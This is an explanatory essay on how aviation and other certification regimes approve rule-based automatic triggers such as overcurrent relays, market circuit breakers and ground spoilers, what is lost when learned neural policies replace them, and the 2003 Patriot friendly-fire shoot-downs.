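# What certification loses when learned policies replace rule-based automatic triggers

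## How an automatic trigger works and how it is approved

An automatic trigger is a device or program that takes a consequential action by itself when its inputs meet a condition. For example, a protective relay disconnects a faulty power line, an air-defence battery launches an interceptor at an incoming missile, and a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall in prices. Classic triggers are rule-based, meaning that people wrote the condition as thresholds and logic that someone else can read and list in full. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the evidence for a system's safety is sufficient for a stated use. It developed around such written conditions, which allowed an examiner to compare the rule with the hazard and then check the device against the rule.

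Engineers can now fit the trigger condition to data instead of writing it. The result is a learned policy, a function from inputs to actions whose parameters come from training. It may pick up patterns that nobody has managed to express as a threshold. Whether an authority can accept it on the kind of evidence used for rule-based triggers depends on what that evidence consisted of.

Any trigger can go wrong in two ways. In a false trip, it acts when it should not, as when the relay blacks out a healthy district or the battery fires on a friendly aircraft. In a missed trip, it fails to act when it should, and the line burns or the missile lands. Lowering the threshold catches more real faults but also trips on more harmless surges, and raising it does the opposite. As long as harmful and harmless events can produce similar readings, no setting removes both errors, so whoever picks the threshold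 also picks a balance between them, which a written rule states as a number.

People are usually left out of the decision because there is too little time. A badly overloaded power line may need cutting off within a third of a second. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system and judged the engagement of a ballistic missile too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part. Markets move more slowly, so the case for automatic trading halts rests more on coordination. Every exchange has to stop at the same moment, and a threshold fixed in advance avoids arguments about when to stop while prices are falling.

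### Three written rules

According to Hawley, Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it. This default came under scrutiny after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

An overcurrent relay has a simpler job. It measures the current in a line and sends a trip signal if the current stays too high for too long. The engineer who installs it chooses a pickup current, written Is, below which the relay never trips, and a time multiplier setting, TMS, which stretches or shortens the delay. The delay also depends on how large the current is, through a curve from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide standards body. Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables*, part of a manufacturer's manual, lists the constants of the curve known as standard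 inverse. With the time multiplier included, it reads:

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the time to trip in seconds and I is the measured current. If a relay has a pickup of 400 amperes and a TMS of 0.1, and a fault drives the current on its line to 4,000 amperes, the ratio I/Is is 10. Ten to the power 0.02 is about 1.0471, so subtracting 1 leaves 0.0471. Dividing 0.14 by 0.0471 gives 2.97, and multiplying by the TMS gives a trip time of about 0.30 seconds.

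At twice the pickup current the same relay takes 1.00 second, and at twenty times it takes 0.23. As the current falls towards the pickup value, the denominator approaches zero and the delay grows without limit. The longer delay at lower currents is useful because a motor drawing extra current as it starts does little harm in a second, while a short circuit can do a great deal. Engineers can also use the delays to make relays along a line trip in order. If the next relay towards the power station has the same pickup current but a TMS of 0.2, it takes 0.59 seconds to trip for a fault at ten times that current. The relay nearest the damage therefore acts first, and the rest of the line keeps its supply.

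Schneider Electric also lists two steeper curves, "very inverse" and "extremely inverse", which would trip the relay in about 0.15 and 0.08 seconds at ten times pickup and a TMS of 0.1. Once an engineer has chosen a curve and two settings, anyone with a calculator can work out what the relay should do at any steady current.

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the line. It is a heavy switch that opens the circuit on a signal from a relay or from its own sensor. The US stock market's "circuit breaker" is a rule for halting trading rather than a physical switch. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out three thresholds, based on how far the S&P 500 share index falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time in the trading day stops it for the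 rest of the day. For example, after a close of 7,000 points, the triggers would be 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger only once a day, so if the market falls further after a Level 1 halt, trading continues until the total fall reaches 13%.

Those percentages were still current in September 2026, when the exchange MIAX Pearl (2026) filed a small amendment to the rule. Several exchanges were preparing for the 23-hour trading day, which Nam (2026), in *It's called '23/5'*, reported as starting on 6 December. The old text halted trading after a Level 3 fall "for the remainder of the trading day". Because the new overnight session would open at 9 p.m., trading could have restarted the same evening, hours after a 20% fall. The amendment instead sets an explicit restart time of 4:00 a.m. or later on the following trading day, and MIAX Pearl expected the other exchanges to file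 the same change. Although the thresholds were unchanged and no software had failed, the longer trading day altered what the rule would do, and people could see this by reading one phrase, before a crash occurred.

### How airborne software wins approval

Civil aviation has an unusually explicit procedure for turning a written rule into an approved one. The authorities, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recognise documents from industry bodies as acceptable ways to comply, rather than dictating exact practices. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the usual route through these documents: ARP4754A and ARP4761 for the aircraft and its systems, then DO-178C for software.

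Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an airliner's wings after touchdown to cut lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Suppose a program raises them automatically when three conditions are all true: the crew has armed the system (A), the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight (B), and the throttles are at idle (C). The rule is A AND B AND C.

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they break the aircraft down into functions, list the ways each can fail and rate how bad each failure would be. They rate the two spoiler errors separately. A missed trip lengthens the landing roll, while a false trip a few metres above the runway could cause a crash. The severity of a failure determines how rare it must be. A catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, according to the table that Durand and colleagues reproduce from ARP4754A.

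Severity also sets the assurance level, which is how rigorous the developer's evidence has to be. Levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that aviation relies on these levels instead of measured failure rates because the statistical methods that work well for physical parts do not carry over to software, and nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality. A laboratory can estimate how fast a bolt wears out, but a misplaced OR is in the program from the start and stays hidden until the right inputs arrive. The authority therefore asks for more thorough work where a failure would be more serious.

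The developer then writes requirements, from high-level ones ("deploy only when armed, on the ground and at idle") down to low-level ones that a programmer can code directly, such as how much load on the landing gear counts as weight on the wheels. Traceability means documenting the links, in both directions, between each requirement and the part of the design that carries it out. Durand and colleagues describe how DO-178C links each requirement to the code that implements it, the test cases that check that code and the test results. Following the links forwards exposes requirements that nobody implemented, and following them backwards exposes code that serves no requirement.

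Testers write their cases from the requirements, not from the code. A tester who starts from the code tends to take whatever it does as correct, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer left out. But tests written from requirements can miss behaviour that nobody asked for. Testers look for it by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues, from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA, give the structural coverage that DO-178B requires at each level. Its successor, DO-178C, kept the same scale.

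| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements the tests must cover | Structure the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statements |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

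Statement coverage means that every statement in the program has run at least once. For the spoiler rule, one test with all three conditions true is enough to run the line that raises the panels. A program with OR typed in place of AND would also pass that test. Decision coverage requires the whole condition to come out both true and false, so the tester adds a case with the system unarmed and the other two conditions true. A program that checks only the arming switch and ignores the wheels and the throttles would still pass both tests.

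Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that hole. In addition to decision coverage, each condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each condition on its own can change the outcome. Four tests do this for the spoiler rule:

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: throttles at idle | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Deploy |
| 2 | False | True | True | Stay down |
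| 3 | True | False | True | Stay down |
| 4 | True | True | False | Stay down |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A has an effect of its own. Comparing test 1 with test 3 shows the same for B, and with test 4 for C. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n. Three conditions therefore need at least four tests instead of eight, and 36 conditions need at least 37 instead of roughly 69 billion, the last of which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Decisions that large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five level A avionics units from 1995, in which about four in five of some 20,000 expressions had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

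Four tests out of eight leave four combinations untried, and MC/DC provides no direct evidence about those. It is useful because it checks the tests against the program's code. Suppose the spoiler code contained a stray extra clause that raised the panels when all three conditions were false. All four tests would still pass, but the coverage analysis would fail because none of the tests makes any condition in the stray clause decide the outcome. An engineer would then have to find out whether a test was missing, someone had forgotten to write down a requirement, or the clause didn't belong in the program. The method needs readable logic, broken into meaningful conditions, and a neural network has hardly any logic of that kind for a coverage tool to measure.

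### Type tests

Many triggers reach the market by a shorter route, the product type test. A laboratory takes a sample of the finished device, feeds it known inputs and compares its response with the specification. IEC's *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2009) specifies the accuracy required of overcurrent relays and how to test it. The laboratory checks the current at which the relay starts and the lower current at which it resets, and times the trip at a set of test points. Among other things, it also checks whether the relay reacts too readily to the lopsided waveform at the start of a fault, and how far it continues towards a trip after the current has dropped. The laboratory records the results in a type test report.

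All of this takes place at the relay's terminals. The examiner does not need to know whether a spinning disc or a microprocessor produces the delay, and does not trace any code to a requirement. The US market breaker also undergoes a behavioural check, but of the whole system rather than a product sample. Certain member firms must join at least one industry-wide test of the mechanism each year, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

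A type test doesn't examine where a device's behaviour came from, but it still relies on the written rule, so it may not suit a learned policy. A few measurements are enough to assess a relay's whole operating range because the tester already knows the curve. If the relay trips on time at two, five, ten and twenty times pickup, it is reasonable to expect the right time at seven, since one smooth formula joins the points and only one quantity varies. Without that formula, or when the decision depends on thousands of samples of a waveform at once, each passed test shows little about conditions that weren't tested.

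### Learned policies and frozen models

A learned policy, like a written rule, takes inputs and returns an action. It computes the action using a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them in a neural network. A training procedure sets the parameters, so nobody chooses them individually. The procedure starts from more or less arbitrary values and changes them step by step until the function does well on some measure. The two main kinds of training use different measures.

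In supervised learning the training data come with the right answers attached. The aviation news outlet The Air Current, in its glossary of machine-learning terms, gives the example of images in which people have labelled each object as an airplane, a bird or a drone. For a relay, the data might be recorded waveforms, each with the label "fault" or "no fault". The procedure searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average error

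(1/N) × Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where x_i is one of the N recordings, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the function's answer and L a penalty for the distance between answer and label.

Reinforcement learning needs no labels. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for what follows. Training adjusts the parameters to maximise the total reward. Suppose the designer of a relay gives 1 point for cutting off a real fault, subtracts 5 for a false trip and gives nothing for staying idle. If the probability of a real fault is p, tripping earns p − 5(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p exceeds 5/6, so an ideally trained policy would trip when a fault is more than about 83% likely. The designer still chooses the balance between false and missed trips and can defend that choice. But no one has written down which waveforms fall on which side of the 83% line. That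 boundary exists only in the parameters, whereas anyone could compute the boundary for the overcurrent relay.

Durand and colleagues limit their proposal for certification to frozen models, whose parameters no longer change after installation. They exclude models that keep learning in service, because such a model soon becomes one that nobody has verified. A frozen neural network performs a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons with fixed numbers, and the same input yields the same output each time.

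The Air Current notes that people often call conventional software "deterministic" to distinguish it from machine learning, but that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic too. The hardware matters because some processors add numbers in a varying order and so round them differently from run to run, though engineers can control this. A test engineer can run the same recorded fault through a frozen relay network a thousand times and get a thousand identical decisions. An investigator can replay the inputs that led to an accident and watch the error happen again. Certification therefore keeps determinism when a frozen network replaces a rule. The network's behaviour is as repeatable as the spoiler program's, but engineers cannot trace any of its parameters to a specific requirement.

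## What aviation standards cannot do with a learned component

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the written rule for deploying ground spoilers with a neural network. The rule requires weight on the wheels, so the spoilers may rise late after a gentle touchdown, when the landing gear can take up the load slowly. The network takes the last half-second of readings from the landing gear, wheel-speed sensors, accelerometers and radio altimeter, and computes a score between 0 and 1. If the crew has armed the system and the score exceeds 0.5, the spoilers rise. Engineers trained the network on recordings of landings in which people had marked the moment of touchdown, then froze its parameters.

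The manufacturer now has to take this network through the approval procedure for airborne software. Regulators and industry have worked out in some detail which parts of that procedure would cause problems. Much of this work comes from a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. Its first publication was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually known by its subtitle, the Statement of Concerns. The committee compared the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with the way people normally develop machine learning, and concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, group the difficulties under requirements, traceability, verification,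 robustness and deployment. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which want to certify such systems. For military systems, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, also find that current standards do not cover the move from rules to data.

Documents of this kind compare a procedure with a technology. They can show, by an argument any engineer can check, that the technology lacks something a step of the procedure requires. They contain no failure rates, so they give no reason to think that the spoiler network would fail more or less often than the written rule.

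### Requirements and traces

The manufacturer can still write the high-level requirement, for example that the panels must rise within a fifth of a second of touchdown and never in the air. Below that, the old program had a written requirement for how much load counts as weight on the wheels. The network has no written equivalent, because it learns from recordings which combinations of readings count as a touchdown. If the recordings include no landing on one wheel in a strong crosswind, the requirement has a gap, and a reviewer has no text in which to find it.

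EASA instead writes requirements for the data. Its concept papers, which are non-binding guidance for applicants, ask the developer to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. For the spoilers these might include runway surfaces, winds, aircraft weights and rates of descent. The developer then sets criteria for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the recordings and checks the recordings against them. A reviewer can at least ask whether the domain includes crosswinds and whether anyone recorded landings in them.

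This is a real gain, but the number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. Eight factors with five bands each make 390,625 combinations, so a collection of 50,000 landings would leave at least 87% of them without an example. The developer has to argue that the network behaves sensibly between those examples, and has no formula like the relay's curve to support that argument.

Traceability is a bigger problem. In the old program, an engineer who changed the load threshold could follow the links to one line of code and a few tests. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed the objectives of the software standard DO-178C and concluded that a learned model cannot meet the ones on traceability. They consider it practically impossible to match the trained parameters to particular functions.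 FAA slides (2024) describe the same difficulty, especially for low-level requirements.

DO-178C has a category for data files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code. A file of network parameters seems to fit this category, but a developer who classified it this way would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues think this is practical for small, simple tables and impossible for a large network.

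EASA instead asks the developer to document how each version of the model was produced, from the raw recordings through data preparation and training runs to the installed model. If the spoilers deploy wrongly, investigators can use these records to look for mislabelled landings. They still cannot identify the part of the network that implements the rule to keep the spoilers retracted in flight.

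In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the proposal's opening chapters, the agency treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot link an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the conditions for which the developer prepared the system. This helps with an aircraft that strays outside those conditions but does little for a false trip on an ordinary approach, which would fall within them.

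### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage fails in a different way, because a network passes it too easily. The code for a simple network is short. A loop multiplies the inputs to each unit by that unit's parameters, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. One recorded landing is enough to run every line. The main decision in the code is whether the sum is negative, and in a network of 200 units, some sums will almost certainly be negative and others not during the same run. Since that decision has only one condition, the run also satisfies MC/DC, the strictest of the coverage measures. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input covered 100% of a network's code.

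In the old program, coverage analysis could expose a clause that nobody had asked for. A network might also raise the panels on a strange combination of readings, but that fault would be in its parameters. The loop reads all the parameters on every run, so there would be no unexecuted code to reveal the fault. Researchers have proposed other coverage measures for networks. In 2022, Dmitriev and colleagues judged that new methods for the known problems were often at an early stage, and that nobody had shown how they would together close all the gaps in the standards.

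The proposed substitute is to look at how well the tests cover the inputs. Under EASA's guidance the developer sets performance measures and checks the model on recordings that played no part in training. The developer also has to give a quantified bound on generalisation, which is how well performance carries over to new cases. Such a bound commonly has the form

P(E_new ≤ E_known + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where E_known is the error rate on the recordings, E_new the error rate to expect on new landings, ε a margin and δ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. A statement like this is stronger than "it passed our tests". It normally assumes, though, that the new landings come from the same population as the old ones. If an airline starts flying to an airport with packed snow on the runway, and the recordings contain none, the bound no longer applies.

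How much this matters depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev and colleagues found a legitimate way to meet the existing standard at level D. They treat training as part of system design and give the finished network to the programmers as a low-level requirement. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the untraceable part isn't examined, and ordinary tests against the high-level requirements are enough. At level C the developer must also show that tests cover the low-level requirements, but here the low-level requirement is the network itself, and nobody can read it to work out which tests would be sufficient.

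### Unintended behaviour and the installed copy

Reviewers find many errors in conventional software by reading it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the joint committee's presentation to the FAA, lists among the assumptions behind the current standards that people design software so that other people can understand and audit it. A reviewer who opens the spoiler network finds a table of numbers, none of which looks wrong. The table would look much the same if the network mistakenly raised the panels at 50 feet in gusty air.

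EASA's guidance offers several partial remedies. Developers test the model under abnormal conditions and with noise and small disturbances added to its inputs. They can choose a type of model that is easier to interpret, or use explanation techniques such as heatmaps, which mark the inputs that most influenced an output. The system records data for accident investigators. Where people still cannot get enough insight into the model, EASA expects extra safety measures around it. Robustness tests can reveal bad behaviour before an accident, but only near the cases the testers chose. A heatmap explains one output at a time, so it is more useful for working out why the panels rose on a particular occasion than for finding the conditions in which they will rise next.

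The last of the five difficulties is that the network installed in the aircraft may behave differently from the one engineers trained. Engineers train networks on powerful computers, with software that may be unsuitable for a safety-critical avionics unit. To fit the model into the aircraft, they may have to rewrite it in another programming language or store its parameters with fewer digits. Suppose the panels deploy only when the network's score exceeds 0.5. If the original network computes 0.503 on one landing and the converted one computes 0.498, the panels stay down when the original would have raised them.

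The remedies here are fairly convincing. EASA wants the developer to freeze the model under configuration control, document every conversion and show that no conversion degrades the model's behaviour. If the hardware or software platform changes, the developer must analyse which evidence to produce again. The committee's draft standard adds a check after integration, because testing the software and hardware items separately cannot show that the installed model still matches the trained one. Engineers can play the same recordings into both copies and compare the scores, so a mismatch is much easier to examine than a missing requirement.

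### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls this replacement evidence learning assurance. Through planned, systematic work, the developer must show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The developer must also show that the component is robust and generalises well enough. As with conventional software, the authority relies on careful work, but that work must now cover the data and the training as well as the code.

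Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code, and the right arm goes back up through tests of the parts, the system and the whole aircraft. A learned component needs a further V, which turns the drawing into a W. In the committee's draft, the work on the spoilers would go roughly like this:

1. The system designers carry out the usual hazard assessment and hand over a function, with its assurance level and requirements.
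2. The learning team turns these into requirements for the learned component, including the permitted delay and the operational design domain.
3. It collects the recordings, checks their quality and labels, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
4. It trains the network, freezes it and verifies it against the requirements on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
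5. Software and hardware engineers implement the frozen network under the existing standards.
6. The team confirms that the installed version still performs like the trained one, and conventional system and aircraft tests follow.

The draft introduces a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. The developer assures it as a single unit. For the spoilers, it would include both the network and the code that filters the sensor readings. Including the filter matters because changing it can alter the scores even if the network's parameters all stay the same.

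The scheme is orderly and gives an auditor plenty to inspect, but it is less definite about what counts as enough. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets the objectives but that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA itself described the objectives in its second concept paper, from March 2024, as a usable first set and not yet definitive guidance. A tester can stop once an MC/DC requirement is met, but the developer and the authority have to agree on what counts as "representative" data.

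### Whether to assure the process or measure the model

The FAA is instead concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how people develop a model and too little on evaluating the finished model, Bezzecchi and colleagues report. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six engineering characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and supply evidence that the deployed system meets them. The right-hand column applies each characteristic to the imaginary spoiler network.

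| Characteristic | Meaning | For the spoiler network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | How often the panels rise at the marked moment |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Scores on normal landings, and scores on conditions beyond the stated domain |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Estimated rates of false and missed trips |
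| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good the output is | How far the engineers can rely on a score of 0.9 |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | Change in the score when one accelerometer reads 1% high |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Whether the recordings span the permitted winds and weights |

The FAA has a good argument here. Two teams could follow the same process with equal care, start training from different random values, and end up with networks that disagree on a few unusual landings. Their paperwork would look equally good, so someone would have to test the networks to find out which is safer.

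But a test score can miss failures in conditions that the recordings leave out. If the test set comes from the same airports as the training set and neither includes snow, a network that fails on snow will still score well. Records of how people collected the data could reveal the gap. A test set that estimates an error rate of one in ten thousand also falls far short of showing that a system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and the FAA's list includes no measure for failures that rare.

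The two camps are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as performance-based, EASA demands performance tests on independent data, and the FAA's list includes the completeness of the data. They differ over which evidence should matter most. Even this difference is expensive for manufacturers, since a company that sells on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

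### The Collins cruise-level function

One learned function has already gone through much of this with the FAA. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. The FAA handled it through an Issue Paper, its process for settling how an applicant may show compliance when existing guidance does not answer the questions a design raises. This fits the incremental approach in the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, which separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency intends to approve the fixed kind first.

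Collins and the FAA chose the function because it carried little risk. It has assurance level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence that the company submitted. This evidence covered the network's design, the conditions in which it would operate, the data and their collection and curation, and the tools and settings used in training. It also included test results for accuracy, reliability and the other criteria for the advice. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved Issue Paper that applies to several of its equipment standards.

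Collins could not claim a lower level of assurance for the network on the grounds that it was only one software part of a larger system. EASA takes the same position on learned components.

The case shows that an authority can accept a neural network within the existing framework, and it fits what Dmitriev and colleagues had worked out in theory for level D. But it is weak support for a learned trigger, because the cruise-level function takes no action of its own and a pilot has minutes to reject a poor suggestion. Collins's network also stands in for a known algorithm, so in principle engineers can run the slow algorithm on any input and check the network's answer. The spoiler team has no such algorithm for the moment of touchdown. If it did, the manufacturer would have little reason to train a network.

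### Levels A and B, and reinforcement learning

A false trip of the spoilers a few metres above the runway could cause a crash, so the hazard assessment would put the spoiler network at level A. The first issue of the draft standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and only up to level C, so the developer could not use it for this network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

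The standard is also late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a meeting scheduled for 7 December 2026 and a target date of 31 December.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning cannot be approved under this first issue at any level. The committee has left the technique to Issue 2, and EUROCAE lists a separate analysis of the gaps for June 2027. Once frozen, such a policy may be the same sort of function as a supervised network, but the evidence for it is different. In supervised learning, an auditor can take a recording and check whether its label is right. A policy trained on rewards in a simulator has no labels, so the auditor has to ask whether the reward expresses what the designers wanted and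 whether the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one. The FAA's list has the same problem, because its definition of precision depends on having expected outputs to compare with.

EASA published its formal proposal for new rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension. EASA (2026) announced that Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper does add reinforcement learning, along with "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The agency took comments until 12 August. A developer with a reward-trained policy therefore has some proposed European guidance but no finished standard to follow.

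EASA has been more cautious about the top assurance levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its position that it will at first accept only applications whose learned components include no level A or B items. EASA told the trade magazine that published Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that NPA 2025-07 rules out learning during operation and initially limits how critical an AI system may be. The announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions no change for levels A and B.

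The best argument for keeping learned components out of these levels is that the extra evidence separating level A from level D is either unavailable for a network or trivial to produce. If an authority granted level A to the spoiler network today, the evidence behind the label would be much closer to level D. Every aircraft of the type would carry the same frozen network, so a hidden fault would be present in the whole fleet. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if people cannot understand or track how they reach their decisions.

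The objection is that such limits can also lead to deaths. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, in some cases one that conventional methods could not achieve. It gave no figures, but suppose that in every 100 million landings the spoiler network prevents five fatal runway overruns and causes one crash through a false trip. Passengers would be safer with the network, but it would not qualify, because with flights of two hours on average, one crash in 200 million flight hours is five times the permitted rate for a catastrophic failure.

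EASA has proposed a partial answer, which *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls refreshingly optimistic. If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, a dedicated EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one. A level B function might then drop to level C, the highest that ED-324 will cover. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, so the spoiler network would keep its current assurance level.

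The objection is right in principle, because a procedure that counts only the harm a device may do will sometimes reject one that would have saved more people than it killed. But someone has to establish the figures first. The five prevented overruns might show up in trials and accident records. The single false trip in 100 million landings is the kind of rare, unintended behaviour that the available tests are poor at finding, and if the true number were ten, the network would kill more people than it saved. The limit was set because this evidence was missing, and the case for an exception depends on the same evidence.

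Some researchers are trying to build that evidence in another form. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system, assigned level A for the research, that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. They constructed arguments for three "overarching properties" instead of working through the objectives of DO-178C. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need, correctness means that the system does what the specification requires, and innocuity means that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. Each argument rests on premises that the developer must support with evidence. Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because it concerns the unrequested behaviour that structural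 coverage used to help expose.

The FAA sponsored the study, but it does not represent FAA policy. Paul and colleagues call for further work on whether the approach is robust and practical. Their arguments so far concern networks trained by supervised learning, though they think other techniques might fit the approach too.

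## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003: written rules that failed

The case for keeping learned components out of the most critical functions assumes that written rules give real protection. The US Army's experience with Patriot during the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003 challenges that assumption. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's computer used criteria programmed by people to distinguish missiles from aircraft, and both launches were false trips.

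### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot interceptor hit the second, ZG710, at 17,938 feet, just after it had begun its descent, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. The board had the flight recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and US witnesses.

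The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal, coming straight at them. Patriot's software recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded challenge that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. The battery challenged the track and got no answer, so the track now met all the criteria. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the crew launched.

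The board listed eight contributory factors, beginning with the criteria themselves. Patriot's developers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that they included a Tornado descending towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, would still have prevented the launch. The equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach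 battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board believed that this isolation might have made the codes harder to get. Isolation also left the battery's crew without the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. Neither source explains the difference, though the two estimates may start from different moments. The crew might have had time to call the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but they could barely have read the display in ten seconds.

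### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. As Hawley recounted in 2017, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

The system later reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3, an interceptor that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

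In effect, the firing rule had the same form as the ground-spoiler rule: fire if the computer has classified the track as a ballistic missile AND the battery is in automatic mode AND a launcher is ready. On Hawley's account, this logic worked as written. The tactical director made a launcher ready, either not knowing or having forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model to the Tornado case. In this model, components that all work correctly can still cause an accident through their interactions. That description fits the F/A-18 launch well from the time the false track appeared. The standby procedure and preparing the launchers were both sensible precautions, but together with automatic mode they turned a preparatory order into a launch.

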